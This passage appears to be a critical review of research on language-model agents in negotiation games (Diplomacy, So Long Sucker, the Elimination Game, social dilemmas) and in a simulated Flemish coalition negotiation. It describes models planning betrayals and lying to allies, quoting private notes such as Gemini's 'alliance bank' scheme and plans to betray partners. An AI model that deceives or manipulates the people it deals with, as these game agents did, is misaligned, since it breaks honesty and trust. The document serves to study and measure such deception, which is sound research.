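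A simpler explanation is that only some promises require action. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving the other power alone, but to keep a promise of support it must write one particular order correctly on the next turn. The judge's instructions treat failing to provide promised support as a breach, just like attacking an ally. An agent that did nothing would therefore keep nearly all its promises of neutrality and break every promise of support.

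The software also makes it unusually hard to order support for an ally. Its list of possible orders includes supports for the agent's own units but not for other powers' units, so the model has to work out from the map the orders it needs to keep a promise of support. Duffy and colleagues report that models rarely used support orders and often wrote invalid ones. Only about half of the legal orders to support a move worked, but this figure matters less here because an ally that wrote the right order kept its promise even if an enemy's attack then cancelled the support.

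The results of Yao and colleagues support the same conclusion. None of o1's orders to support other powers succeeded, with or without negotiation. GPT-4o's support orders succeeded 25% of the time without negotiation and 40% with it. The failures in games without negotiation can't have been betrayals, because the agents had made no promises.

Difficulty can't explain the broken promises to attack together, because ordinary moves are easy to write and mostly succeed. The judging method may explain some of them. The first judge was told to look for implicit agreements, including sentences that begin "Let's" or "We should", and the second looked only at the next set of orders. If France proposed to Italy that they attack Germany together and Italy never replied, or if the two planned the attack for the following year, the judges could have recorded a broken promise.

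It's also doubtful that promises of support limit freedom most. A promise of support ties up one unit for one turn, but a non-aggression pact with a neighbour rules out attacks by every unit for as long as it lasts. If the models were breaking their most restrictive promises, we might expect them to break these pacts most often. Yet every model kept its defensive promises more often than its promises of support.

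The models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, which are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. This finding fits the strategic explanation better, but agents also have more opportunities to break promises to neighbours, because a unit can usually attack or support only what is nearby.

So the pattern across types of promise doesn't show that the models understood what they would give up by keeping their promises. Some of the breaches were probably deliberate, and the existing records could help identify them. After each round of talks, every agent notes which agreements it intends to keep, but the judge sees only the promises and orders, not these notes. An agent that meant to provide support but didn't order it probably made a mistake or changed its plan late, while one that had already decided not to provide it betrayed its ally. *When Agents Lie* describes a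 similar method for other games, which has each agent state its plan privately before announcing anything.

### Two games played by Kimi K2

Duffy and colleagues illustrate deliberate betrayal with a game in which Kimi K2 played France. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and presented the choice as peace or war. In return, it offered to move one of its own armies to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied, but in spring 1908 France used the army in Tuscany to attack Rome. It wrote in its diary that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion.

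France clearly planned the attack, but whether it knowingly broke its word is less clear. It had explicitly promised the move to Tuscany but had only implied that peace would last. The diary excerpt that Duffy and colleagues quote doesn't mention the agreement, which was more than a year old in game time. France may have decided to break the agreement, or its notes may no longer have included it.

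In the second game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended its position. Russia then moved on Ankara, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre. Kimi K2 accepted defeat politely and passed Russia information about Italy's plans.

Duffy and colleagues take the contrast between the games as a sign that Kimi K2 assesses its opponents and adapts to them. However, Kimi K2 had the advantage as France and was under attack as Turkey, so the difference may come from its position on the board. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying the same position with a different model as the opponent. This is fairly easy because the software can restart a game from any chosen turn.

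### How much depends on the instructions

Mistral Small originally ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time, which wins little territory. Duffy and colleagues rewrote its instructions three times. The first version told it to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second, and the hold rate fell to 45.8%. The second emphasised that nearly every hold wastes a turn, and the rate fell to 40.8%. The third claimed that holding never wins, told the model to think of its units as conquistadors, and required it to name the centres it would capture. The rate then fell to 24.1%.

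With the same instructions, Devstral Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. The rules and payoffs hadn't changed, so the original passivity was not a firm strategic judgement. But besides changing the tone, the new instructions gave tactical advice and examples of support orders, and a model may have learned from these how to play better.

An agent that holds most of its units will keep its non-aggression pacts and fail to join its allies' attacks, regardless of how much it values those allies. Telling an agent to put its own attacks first also tells it how much to value its allies. Duffy and colleagues measured how the new instructions affected orders and victories, but not promises.

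Some newer models are sensitive to instructions too. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that more aggressive instructions turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a strong contender, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them.

Other players can also influence an agent through their messages. In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which every other power, played by Mistral Small, labelled Turkey an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of talks to improve its relations. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Messages that posed as binding commands succeeded 31% of the time and changed the labels much more. The test doesn't show whether a power that dropped the label would have helped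 Turkey on the board.

### Do models negotiate like people?

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines what players say to each other rather than whether they keep their promises. It uses a model to label messages from 4,000 games between humans with eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising.

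Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five or six centres. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the gains, because players whose plans are going well may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them. When Li and colleagues took message length into account, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but reassurance and sharing information were associated with losses.

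They then gave three small models 1,000 situations from these games and asked each to write the next message. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was furthest from it. This model tended to affirm the alliance and express confidence in it without proposing concrete orders. Without such orders, an ally has little to act on, and nobody can check later whether the sender kept its word.

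The models' messages also lacked much of the humour, hedging and openness about changing plans found in human messages. A human player might promise to check again before the deadline, or admit that a proposal mainly benefits one side. Such messages may help an alliance survive a change of plan, since the ally hears about the change before orders are due.

Li and colleagues further trained the models on 18,420 messages that humans had written in phases when they were gaining centres. This brought all three closer to the human mix of tactics, and the R1-trained model changed the most. Its messages began to include multi-step plans that gave each ally a role. But the models never played a full game, so we don't know whether they would have won more often or kept more of their promises.

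### Every's public games

The best-known stories about models in Diplomacy come from games that the media company Every began streaming in June 2025. Eighteen models took part, seven at a time. *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' summary on Product Hunt, describes OpenAI's o3 as a master manipulator that won by lying and backstabbing, and says Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Alfaro reports in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game* that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns.

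These stories don't include counts of promises made and broken, and they aren't independent of the study by Duffy and colleagues, since Duffy built the game for Every. The study doesn't confirm them, because the four models whose promises it tracked did not include o3 or any version of Claude. It does show that o3 stayed on good terms with other powers as it grew, but this would be true whether o3 was a skilled deceiver or a dependable ally.

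Every also quotes a threat from DeepSeek's R1 to burn an opponent's fleet, and describes its aggression as unprompted. That may be an overstatement, because the standard instructions in the published software call for every agent to expand aggressively, and a model trained on text about the game will have seen examples of players writing in character. A dramatic message is also poor evidence of a plan to attack unless the orders match it.

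CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks slightly newer models in its *Diplomacy Arena*. Gemini 3 Pro is first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. Kimi K2 has 53%. All of these models date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026. It also measures how well a model plays rather than how often it keeps its promises.

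## When do agents turn on their allies, and do they plan it?

In games with a single winner, every alliance has to end, but not necessarily in betrayal. Two players who agree to cooperate until a third is out can then stop cooperating without breaking a promise. An agent betrays its ally only if it stops sooner or had promised more than that. To judge how an alliance ended, we therefore need to know what the agent promised and whether it planned from the start to break that promise.

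### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players, each with chips of their own colour, take turns placing chips on piles. A player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips must leave unless another player donates some, and the last player left wins. Players bargain over these donations, but nothing enforces what they promise in return.

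In January 2026, a developer had four models play the game against each other. Each agent could send public messages and had an optional tool for private notes. The developer published the results in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* and a later follow-up with the same main title. Games with three chips per player lasted about 17 turns, and those with seven lasted about 55.

| Share of games won | Short games | Long games, first write-up | Long games, follow-up |
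|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | – | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | – | 10% |

The two versions report different results for the long games. All of those percentages are multiples of ten, so they may come from as few as ten games, in which case the gap between 90% and 70% is only two games. The total number of games also differs, with 162 in the first write-up and 146 in the follow-up, probably because the follow-up leaves out 16 games between copies of Gemini.

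The reversal is probably real. If all four players were equally good, Gemini would win seven or more of ten games less than 1% of the time. The developer's explanation is that Gemini's manipulation pays off more as a game goes on, while GPT-OSS only reacts to the last move. But Gemini may have just kept better track of the chips. Its opponents were also fairly weak. All three were open-weight models, and two were small by the standards of the time.

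### The alliance bank

Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank", and promised to donate them back "once the board is clean". It later announced that the bank had closed, and in the game the developer quotes, it won shortly afterward.

The developer argues that Gemini never technically lied. That holds only if the board was never "clean", in which case Gemini broke no explicit promise but clearly let its ally expect the chips back. If the board was ever clean, Gemini plainly betrayed its ally. The phrase "alliance bank" appears 23 times in the games against other models, but several of these may come from the same game.

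The private notes are better evidence of planning. The developer found 107 cases in which a note contradicted a public statement. In one, Gemini wrote that it should "ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue", while telling Yellow that they could both win if they worked together. Only one player can win, so the offer was false when Gemini made it.

If each of the 107 cases involves one message, they make up about 2% of the 4,768 messages sent. The share of insincere messages may be much higher, because an agent that writes no notes can't contradict them. GPT-OSS never used the notes tool. The developer concludes that it was "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without caring what is true, whereas Gemini was lying. The unused notes tool is weak evidence for this, since GPT-OSS may have planned its moves without writing them down there.

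In the 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the alliance bank disappeared. The copies instead agreed to take turns fairly, and mentioned "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 times in the other games. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this is weak evidence of fairness, because four identical players would win equally often even if they constantly betrayed each other.

The developer's interpretation is that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. That would require Gemini to judge how strong its opponents are, and the developer doesn't show that it did. Four copies of one model are also likely to propose similar plans and accept each other's proposals. If one suggests a rotation, the other three may simply repeat the idea. Researchers could test the developer's interpretation by giving Gemini opponents that propose a rotation but play badly. (Whether agents favour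 models from their own provider is a separate question, which we discuss later.)

### People against the agents

The developer then let the public play, with one person against three agents. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4%. The three agents together won the other 11.6%, an average of just under 4% each. Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell from 70% to 3.7% against people, which was about average for the agents.

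Only about a tenth of the games that people opened reached the end. The developer checked whether people were quitting when they were losing, and found that the person was already out in only 0.7% of abandoned games. But people can tell they are losing well before they run out of chips, so the true win rate could be somewhat lower.

The agents mostly attacked each other. When an agent captured a pile, it targeted another agent 86% of the time. Random choice would give 67%, since each agent starts with two other agents and one person as opponents. People could let the agents weaken one another and then defeat the survivors. An alliance of all three agents against the person would have prevented this, but the agents seem not to have formed or kept one.

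Lying and manipulation apparently did little to help the agents. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times in 607 games with people. The developer also counted 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in these games, but 1,000 of them were "as promised", which an agent might also write after keeping its word.

The experiments with So Long Sucker show that at least one model will plan a betrayal in writing if the game rewards it. They are one developer's project, and the reported totals are inconsistent (the follow-up adds 146 and 605 games to get 698, but the sum is 751). They also don't show how often other models would do the same.

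### The Elimination Game

*Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur, 2025) describes a larger project, in which 24 models had played roughly 1,200 games by March 2025. The format resembles Agent Island, with secret votes, written reasons and a final jury of eliminated players, but each game has eight agents. In each round, every agent makes a short public statement and ranks the others as partners for a private talk. The agents then pair up and exchange three messages of up to 70 words each before everyone votes.

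Seeking allies too eagerly can get an agent voted out in the first round. According to lechmazur's summaries of the voters' reasons, Llama 3.3 70B, Amazon Nova Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash were often voted out early because other agents saw their alliance-building as a threat.

Near the end of the game, an agent's ally can become a threat to its chances of winning. Suppose A, B and C remain, and A has promised to take B to the final. A expects to win the jury's vote 40% of the time against B and 70% of the time against C. If A has the deciding vote, keeping the promise lowers its expected chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this kind of reason when it turned on its closest ally, P8, which it called "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". Llama 3.3 70B gave a less specific reason for one vote against an ally, saying that the alliance had "run its course".

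Alliances also break when new information comes out. In several games, an agent showed private messages to other players, and the agents who had written them immediately began looking for new partners or targets. In others, an unexpected elimination led the survivors to suspect that one of their allies had voted the wrong way.

In Agent Island, an agent that turns on its allies may lose the jury's votes. Jurors in some finals voted against Llama 3.3 70B because they found its play more self-serving than its opponent's.

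These examples show why agents say they break alliances, but not how often they do it at each stage. lechmazur chose many of the quotations because they were entertaining. The benchmark includes a "buddy betrayal" rate for each model, but it treats any private chat partner as a buddy, whether or not the agent had promised that partner anything. By the last few rounds, an agent may have talked privately with everyone who is left, so almost any vote could count as a betrayal. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

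### Three kinds of broken promise

A **planned betrayal** is one that the agent already intends when it makes the promise. For example, DeepSeek R1 told an ally to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot" while P6, a third agent, was voting with them. If R1 was also promising P6 a place in the final three, it already intended to break that promise.

In **opportunism**, the agent makes a promise it intends to keep, or hasn't yet decided to break, and then knowingly breaks it when something better comes up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's break with P8 looks like opportunism, although earlier notes might show that it had planned the break. Kimi K2's attack on Rome in Diplomacy may be another example.

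A **confused** agent breaks its promise without realising it. Several agents in the Elimination Game lost track of who was still playing, and one proposed targeting P4 after P4 had left. Such an agent might promise an ally its vote and then vote for the wrong player, which isn't a betrayal by our definition.

An ally may be unable to tell confusion from betrayal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet observed that the agent that wanted to target P4 "might be confused or playing both sides". One agent's confusion can also lead another to break an alliance on purpose. In another game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left an alliance because its partner remained confused even after corrections.

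### Recording the plan before the promise

To separate planned betrayal from opportunism, we need a record of what the agent intended before it made a promise. *When Agents Lie*, presented at ICML workshops in 2026, provides one. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, and each chose an action in private. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted one another, and they read these ratings before the next round.

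In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either an expensive dish or a cheap one. An agent that says "cheap" but orders the expensive dish could have come to do so in either of two ways.

| | Private plan | Announcement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deviation | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive |
| Unplanned deviation | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive |

The second row covers both opportunism and confusion, since both leave the same record. The agents also wrote a reason for each final choice, which researchers could use to tell the two apart.

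The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, first in groups where every agent used the same model. Each model made 1,000 decisions in each game. The table shows how often agents did not do what they had announced and, in brackets, the share of those deviations that they had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
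| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Overall, the agents deviated from their announcements in about 49% of decisions, and they planned about 79% of these deviations. In the four cases with the most deviations, they planned over 90% of them. The abstract of *When Agents Lie* lists GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar among the cases above 96%, but the detailed results put it at 32%.

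### Why the rate depends on the game

In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish brings 5 points more enjoyment than the cheap one and adds only 1.20 to what the agent pays, so ordering it leaves the agent 3.80 better off whatever the others order. In Public Goods, an agent gets back only 0.30 for each token it contributes to a shared pool, so it always earns more by keeping its tokens. In both games, an agent that cares only about its own payoff can choose its action before anyone speaks and has no reason to change it, whatever the others say. All six planned shares for these two games are above 90%.

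In the other four games, the best action depends on what the other agents do, and only one of the 11 planned shares is above 90%. In the El Farol Bar, for example, an agent that goes out gains 10 if at most two of the five agents go, and loses 5 if more do. An agent that planned to go may sensibly change its mind when it hears that three others are going. So the high planned shares in the first two games partly reflect rules that give agents little reason to change their plans.

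GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest case of unplanned deviation. In this game, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets 1 point, but all five players lose 5 points if nobody volunteers. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced choice in 10% of decisions in the first round and in about a third from the fourth round on. The researchers suggest that it learned to let others volunteer once they had said they would. This would be opportunism, though not very successful, since the agents lost an average of 0.73 points per round. At least 15% of the rounds must therefore have had no volunteer.

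### Lies that betray nobody

GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same figures for the Diner's Dilemma, but their agents behaved in opposite ways. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each ended up with 2 points. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. Each Llama agent that did this planned to say something false, but it didn't betray anyone, because its order left each of the other four 1.20 points better off than the order it had announced would have.

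Llama agents did something similar in the El Farol Bar game. They nearly always announced that they would go, then stayed at home. They earned almost nothing, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each. If we counted broken announcements as betrayals, Llama would look like the most treacherous of the three models, largely because of these two games.

A drop in broken promises can also mislead, because an agent can keep its word more often simply by promising less. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second. Its payoff hardly changed, because it kept ordering the expensive dish and just began announcing that it would. In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude also became much more honest over the ten rounds, but by the last round Claude was contributing an average of about two of its five tokens and GPT-5.2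 almost none.

No model had a sudden increase in broken announcements in the tenth round. This isn't good evidence of loyalty, though, because the instructions didn't specify how many rounds there would be.

### When one model relies on another

The researchers also placed one Llama agent with four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama announced first and averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 points and the others 2.62. These averages are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

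The researchers' explanation is that Llama acts as if announcements were commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This may be part of the explanation, but Llama broke 47% of its own announcements in the games with GPT-5.2, and in groups of its own it gave the others an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5. The pattern also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, with the Llama agents averaging 4.38 points, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. It would therefore be risky to predict from one mixed group which model will lose out in the next.

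### What a written plan can show

If an agent writes that it will say one thing and do another, and then does so, its announcement was false by its own account from the start. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a broken promise alone, because it rules out most cases in which the agent changed its mind or forgot what it had said.

A match between an agent's plan and its action doesn't show that the plan caused the action. Both might come from the same tendency, such as a habit of ordering the expensive dish, and the agent might have acted the same way without writing anything. The program also encourages consistency by showing each agent its plan again just before the final choice. Researchers could test the plan's effect by hiding it at that point, or by replacing it with a different one and seeing whether the agent follows the replacement. If the agent still acted as before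 despite the new plan, something else would be driving the choice.

The measure can also count indecision as planned deception. It compares the announced action with the action in the plan, but each agent hears some of the others' announcements before making its own. An agent might plan to go to the bar, honestly announce that it will stay because others are going, and then change its mind again and go. This would count as planned deception. Researchers could check for such cases because the private plans also include what the agent intends to announce.

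Asking for a plan may make deception look more deliberate. The instructions ask each agent what it plans to do and, separately, what it will say in public, which suggests that the two can differ. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis by the lead author of these experiments, compares the experiments with single-round games in which the experimenters assigned the announcements. For most of the deception in those games, the models' written reasoning showed no sign that they were aware of deceiving anyone.

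Shi also ran a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could talk freely, with no announcement stage. Agents still planned some deception, but it mainly consisted of deliberately keeping quiet about what they had found. A record of promises and actions would not show this, because the agents had said nothing false.

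## Can party agents negotiate a coalition government?

When no party wins a majority, several parties negotiate a coalition agreement, a long text that sets out what their government will do, and then support that government together in parliament. Each party judges the alliance largely by how much of its own programme the agreement includes, whereas a player in So Long Sucker wants only to win and will accept any ally. To play a party in coalition talks, an agent has to know what the party wants and keep demanding it when the others object.

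### Why an ordinary assistant plays a party badly

Post-training discourages partisanship in language models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it has rewarded its models since early 2024 for answers that fit chosen character traits, including some about political even-handedness. This suits a product that supporters of every party use, but it prepares the models poorly to defend one party's manifesto.

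Agents also tend to agree with each other without being told to. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates, each with a neutral moderator, between agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. By the end, most of the agents' positions were close in meaning, and they were closer in seven-round debates than in three-round ones. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents draft constitutions, one agent played a "Hegemon" that was supposed to oppose the rest, but in some debates it agreed with them.

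Partisan agents can drift towards the underlying model's own opinions instead of meeting in the middle. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a third agent with no party, whose opinions stood for the model's own. When the third agent leaned strongly to one side, the partisan on the other side moved towards that position, and the same drift occurred in debates without the third agent. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) finds that leading models lean left or towards the centre and are biased against right-conservative parties. This is a problem for a simulation of Flanders, where the largest party in the 2019 talks, N-VA, is right-wing and nationalist.

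In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models vote on 47 proposals from 2024. Llama 3.1 70B, told only to act as a helpful assistant, voted for 43 of them. The researchers then had it play individual members of parliament, and replaced the speeches it read about each proposal with speeches arguing the opposite. Agents playing centrist members mostly voted as before, while those playing members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more often. A model seems to stay in a role more consistently when the role fits its own leanings.

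Language model agents do not always move towards agreement. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same procedure leads to consensus with some models and to lasting or growing division with others. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, presented at ICML 2026, covers 1,980 discussions in groups of five agents. The agents had a much narrower range of perspectives than people do, but their views spread further apart as they talked, whereas people's views moved closer together. Researchers therefore need to test whether a particular model holds its position.

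### The first simulated coalition talks

*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could predict the content of real coalition agreements. It covered six two-party European governments that took office between 2011 and 2013. GPT-4 labelled each sentence in the parties' manifestos as included, partly included or not included in the real agreement, and no human checked the labels.

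Two agents, one for each party, then negotiated over the sentences one at a time, for at most three rounds each. An agent could support a sentence, oppose it, propose a new wording, or compromise by accepting something it had earlier opposed in exchange for the other agent's support for its own sentence.

With GPT-3.5, the best of the three models, the negotiating agents averaged 46.5 out of 100 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three labels equally. Moghimifar and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 directly, without negotiation, whether each sentence would be in the agreement. This scored 45.7 and did better than the negotiating agents for five of the 12 parties. The agents also had the advantage of feedback based on how well their results matched the real agreement.

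A difference of less than one point is very weak support for Moghimifar and colleagues' conclusion that a simple classifier misses the dynamics of negotiation. Newer models might gain more from negotiating, but a study can show this only if it includes the same comparison.

### How Digital Pantheon works

Digital Pantheon, which Van Mulders and colleagues published in July 2026, simulates the 2019 Flemish coalition talks. Its party agents all run on Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that fits on a consumer computer.

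The program first divides each party's manifesto into passages on a single subject. Gemma then turns each passage into questions that a citizen might ask, each with a partisan answer and an answer to reject. The first stage of the extra training uses only the partisan answers, and the second uses the pairs of answers.

The first stage teaches the model to write "we will" instead of "the party proposes". Van Mulders and colleagues argue that the old habit of neutrality survives underneath and returns when someone challenges the model. The second stage, direct preference optimization, compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since the end of the first:

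gap = 0.1 × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the party's answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

Training widens this gap. If the party's answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. A model can't do this just by learning the party's style, because it must also become less likely to give the neutral answer.

Before each of an agent's turns in the talks, the program searches the manifesto of the agent's party. It adds as many as five relevant passages to the agent's instructions, as limits the agent should not cross.

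The agents negotiate only through the formateur, which collects their positions, writes a draft and revises it over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues chose four because further rounds added little in preliminary runs. By convention the largest party provides the formateur, so the formateur runs on the same tuned model as N-VA's agent, but with instructions to act as a neutral broker. It also receives figures for each party's voting power. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times.

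Finally, a different model, Qwen3.6 27B, traces each clause of the finished agreement back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos and gives the clause one of five labels.

| Label | Origin of the clause | Points | Share of labels | Fully or partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A manifesto, unchanged in substance | 3 | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Diluted | A manifesto, but weaker | 2 | 13.7% | 46.8% |
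| Synthesized | Several competing passages, combined into something new | 1 | 13.7% | 58.9% |
| Pipeline artifact | An opening statement, but no manifesto | 0 | 6.8% | 40.8% |
| Orphan | Neither | 0 | 22.1% | 24.6% |

The three runs produced 2,629 labels. Direct and Diluted clauses, which Van Mulders and colleagues count as anchored in the manifestos, made up 57.4%. Another 28.9% had no valid origin, and most of these were Orphans, clauses the model invented during the talks even though its instructions included passages from the manifestos.

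### Scoring one clause

Van Mulders and colleagues measure each party's influence on the agreement with a **Coalition Influence Score**, the sum of the points for the clauses that came from that party.

One clause in the simulated agreement was a guarantee against "forced school mergers". Qwen matched it to N-VA's manifesto and labelled it Direct, meaning the talks had left it intact, so N-VA received 3 points. If the talks had weakened it, for example to a promise to consult schools before merging them, N-VA would have received 2. If the formateur had combined it with a competing proposal from the Christian democrats of CD&V, each party would have received 1. The agreement also set a target of spending 1.15% of GNP on education. No manifesto passage or opening statement contained this target, so it was an Orphan and no party received points for it.

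On average, N-VA received 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and the liberals of Open Vld 28.2%. The order was the same in all three runs, and N-VA's share ranged from 37.2% to 43.7%.

Van Mulders and colleagues acknowledge that the values 3, 2 and 1 rank the outcomes but don't measure how much each is worth. N-VA earned about three quarters of its points from Direct clauses, so a flatter scale would narrow its lead. A clause on animal welfare counts as much as one on education. Because the score covers only clauses in the final text, a party loses no points for demands it dropped.

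The 2,629 labels probably cover about half as many separate clauses, because Qwen labelled each run twice. In the first run, 390 Direct labels at 3 points each would total 1,170, but the three parties' scores total only 867. Van Mulders and colleagues calculate some margins of error as if all 2,629 labels were independent, which makes those margins too narrow.

### Is a 45.8% match good?

Qwen also checked each simulated clause against the agreement that the three parties signed in 2019. It found full or partial matches for 45.8% of the clauses, but full matches for only 9.9%. Most partial matches contained the right commitment but added a figure or an institution that the real agreement didn't mention. The share of clauses with full or partial matches was highest in education, at 75.0%, and lowest in finance and budget, at 28.3%.

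Clauses that came from a manifesto matched the real agreement more often than Orphans did. Van Mulders and colleagues conclude that tracing can identify unreliable clauses before there is a real agreement to check them against, which would be useful in an audit. But this doesn't show that the agents negotiated realistically. The real parties built their agreement from the same manifestos, so a program that copied manifesto sentences at random would also match it fairly often.

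In the data collected by Moghimifar and colleagues, between 21% and 78% of each party's manifesto sentences were wholly or partly in the real agreement, and the share was above 45.8% for ten of the 12 parties. This comparison is rough because the data come from different countries, a different model assigned the labels, and manifesto sentences may be vaguer than clauses and so easier to match. Van Mulders and colleagues could make an exact comparison by having Qwen grade the 2019 Flemish manifestos against the real agreement. Without it, we can't tell whether 45.8% is better than the manifestos would score with no negotiation.

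The agents also had some information from the real outcome, because the simulation's 22 topics came from the 2019 agreement. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, so its training text may include the agreement and several years of news about the government that signed it.

The link between a clause's origin and its presence in the real agreement may be partly an artefact of the labelling. A vague clause can seem to match almost any text, so Qwen might label it as present in both a manifesto and the real agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues had Qwen repeat the labelling, which measures the labels' consistency but not their accuracy. They leave checking a sample of the labels against human experts to future work.

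The study also didn't test the system with any part removed, so we don't know which parts matter. Ordinary Gemma with manifesto passages in its instructions might have written an equally good agreement. There is evidence that assistants drift towards agreement, so the extra training is a reasonable idea, but we don't know how much it changed these talks.

### What the designers settled in advance

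The real parties took 127 days to reach an agreement, a Flemish record. According to The Brussels Times' *New Flemish government emerges after marathon negotiations*, the talks stalled over the possible entry of Vlaams Belang, a far-right party that had just become the second largest in Flanders. The simulation started with the three eventual partners, so the agents did not have to negotiate whether to include Vlaams Belang.

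Other coalitions were also possible. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, lists 35 seats for N-VA, 23 for Vlaams Belang, 19 for CD&V, 16 for Open Vld, 14 for the Greens, 13 for the Socialists and 4 for the far-left PVDA. A majority required 63 of the 124 seats. No two parties had that many together, but nine combinations of three did, all including N-VA. The agents couldn't leave to form another of these coalitions, so the simulation doesn't test whether the one they negotiated was stable.

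The choice of formateur may have determined which party won. In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues used an untuned Gemma as formateur, but it favoured moderate parties even though it had the figures on voting power. They replaced it with N-VA's tuned model because that model preserved the leverage the figures implied. N-VA then came first in every run. The party's agent may have had a stronger bargaining position, or the party may have benefited from having its own model write the agreement. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the talks with a formateur tuned on CD&V's or Open Vld's manifesto.

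### Voting power among the three partners

The figures the formateur received were **Banzhaf indices**, which measure how often a party's votes are decisive. To calculate them, we list every combination of parties that has a majority, then count for each party the combinations that would lose their majority if it left. A party's index is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts.

Suppose only the three partners exist, and they still need 63 votes.

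| Combination | Seats | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA and CD&V | 54 | No |
| N-VA and Open Vld | 51 | No |
| CD&V and Open Vld | 35 | No |
| All three | 70 | Yes |

The coalition has a majority only if all three parties stay in it. Each party is therefore decisive once and has an index of one third, even though N-VA has more than twice as many seats as Open Vld.

If we include the other four parties in parliament, N-VA is decisive in 40 of 120 cases, and CD&V and Open Vld in 16 each. N-VA then has more power because it can replace either partner. Van Mulders and colleagues write that the formateur received the indices of all parties, but they don't report the values. Depending on the calculation, the indices may have shown that the three partners were equally powerful, or that N-VA was two and a half times as powerful as either of the others.

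| Share within the coalition | N-VA | CD&V | Open Vld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
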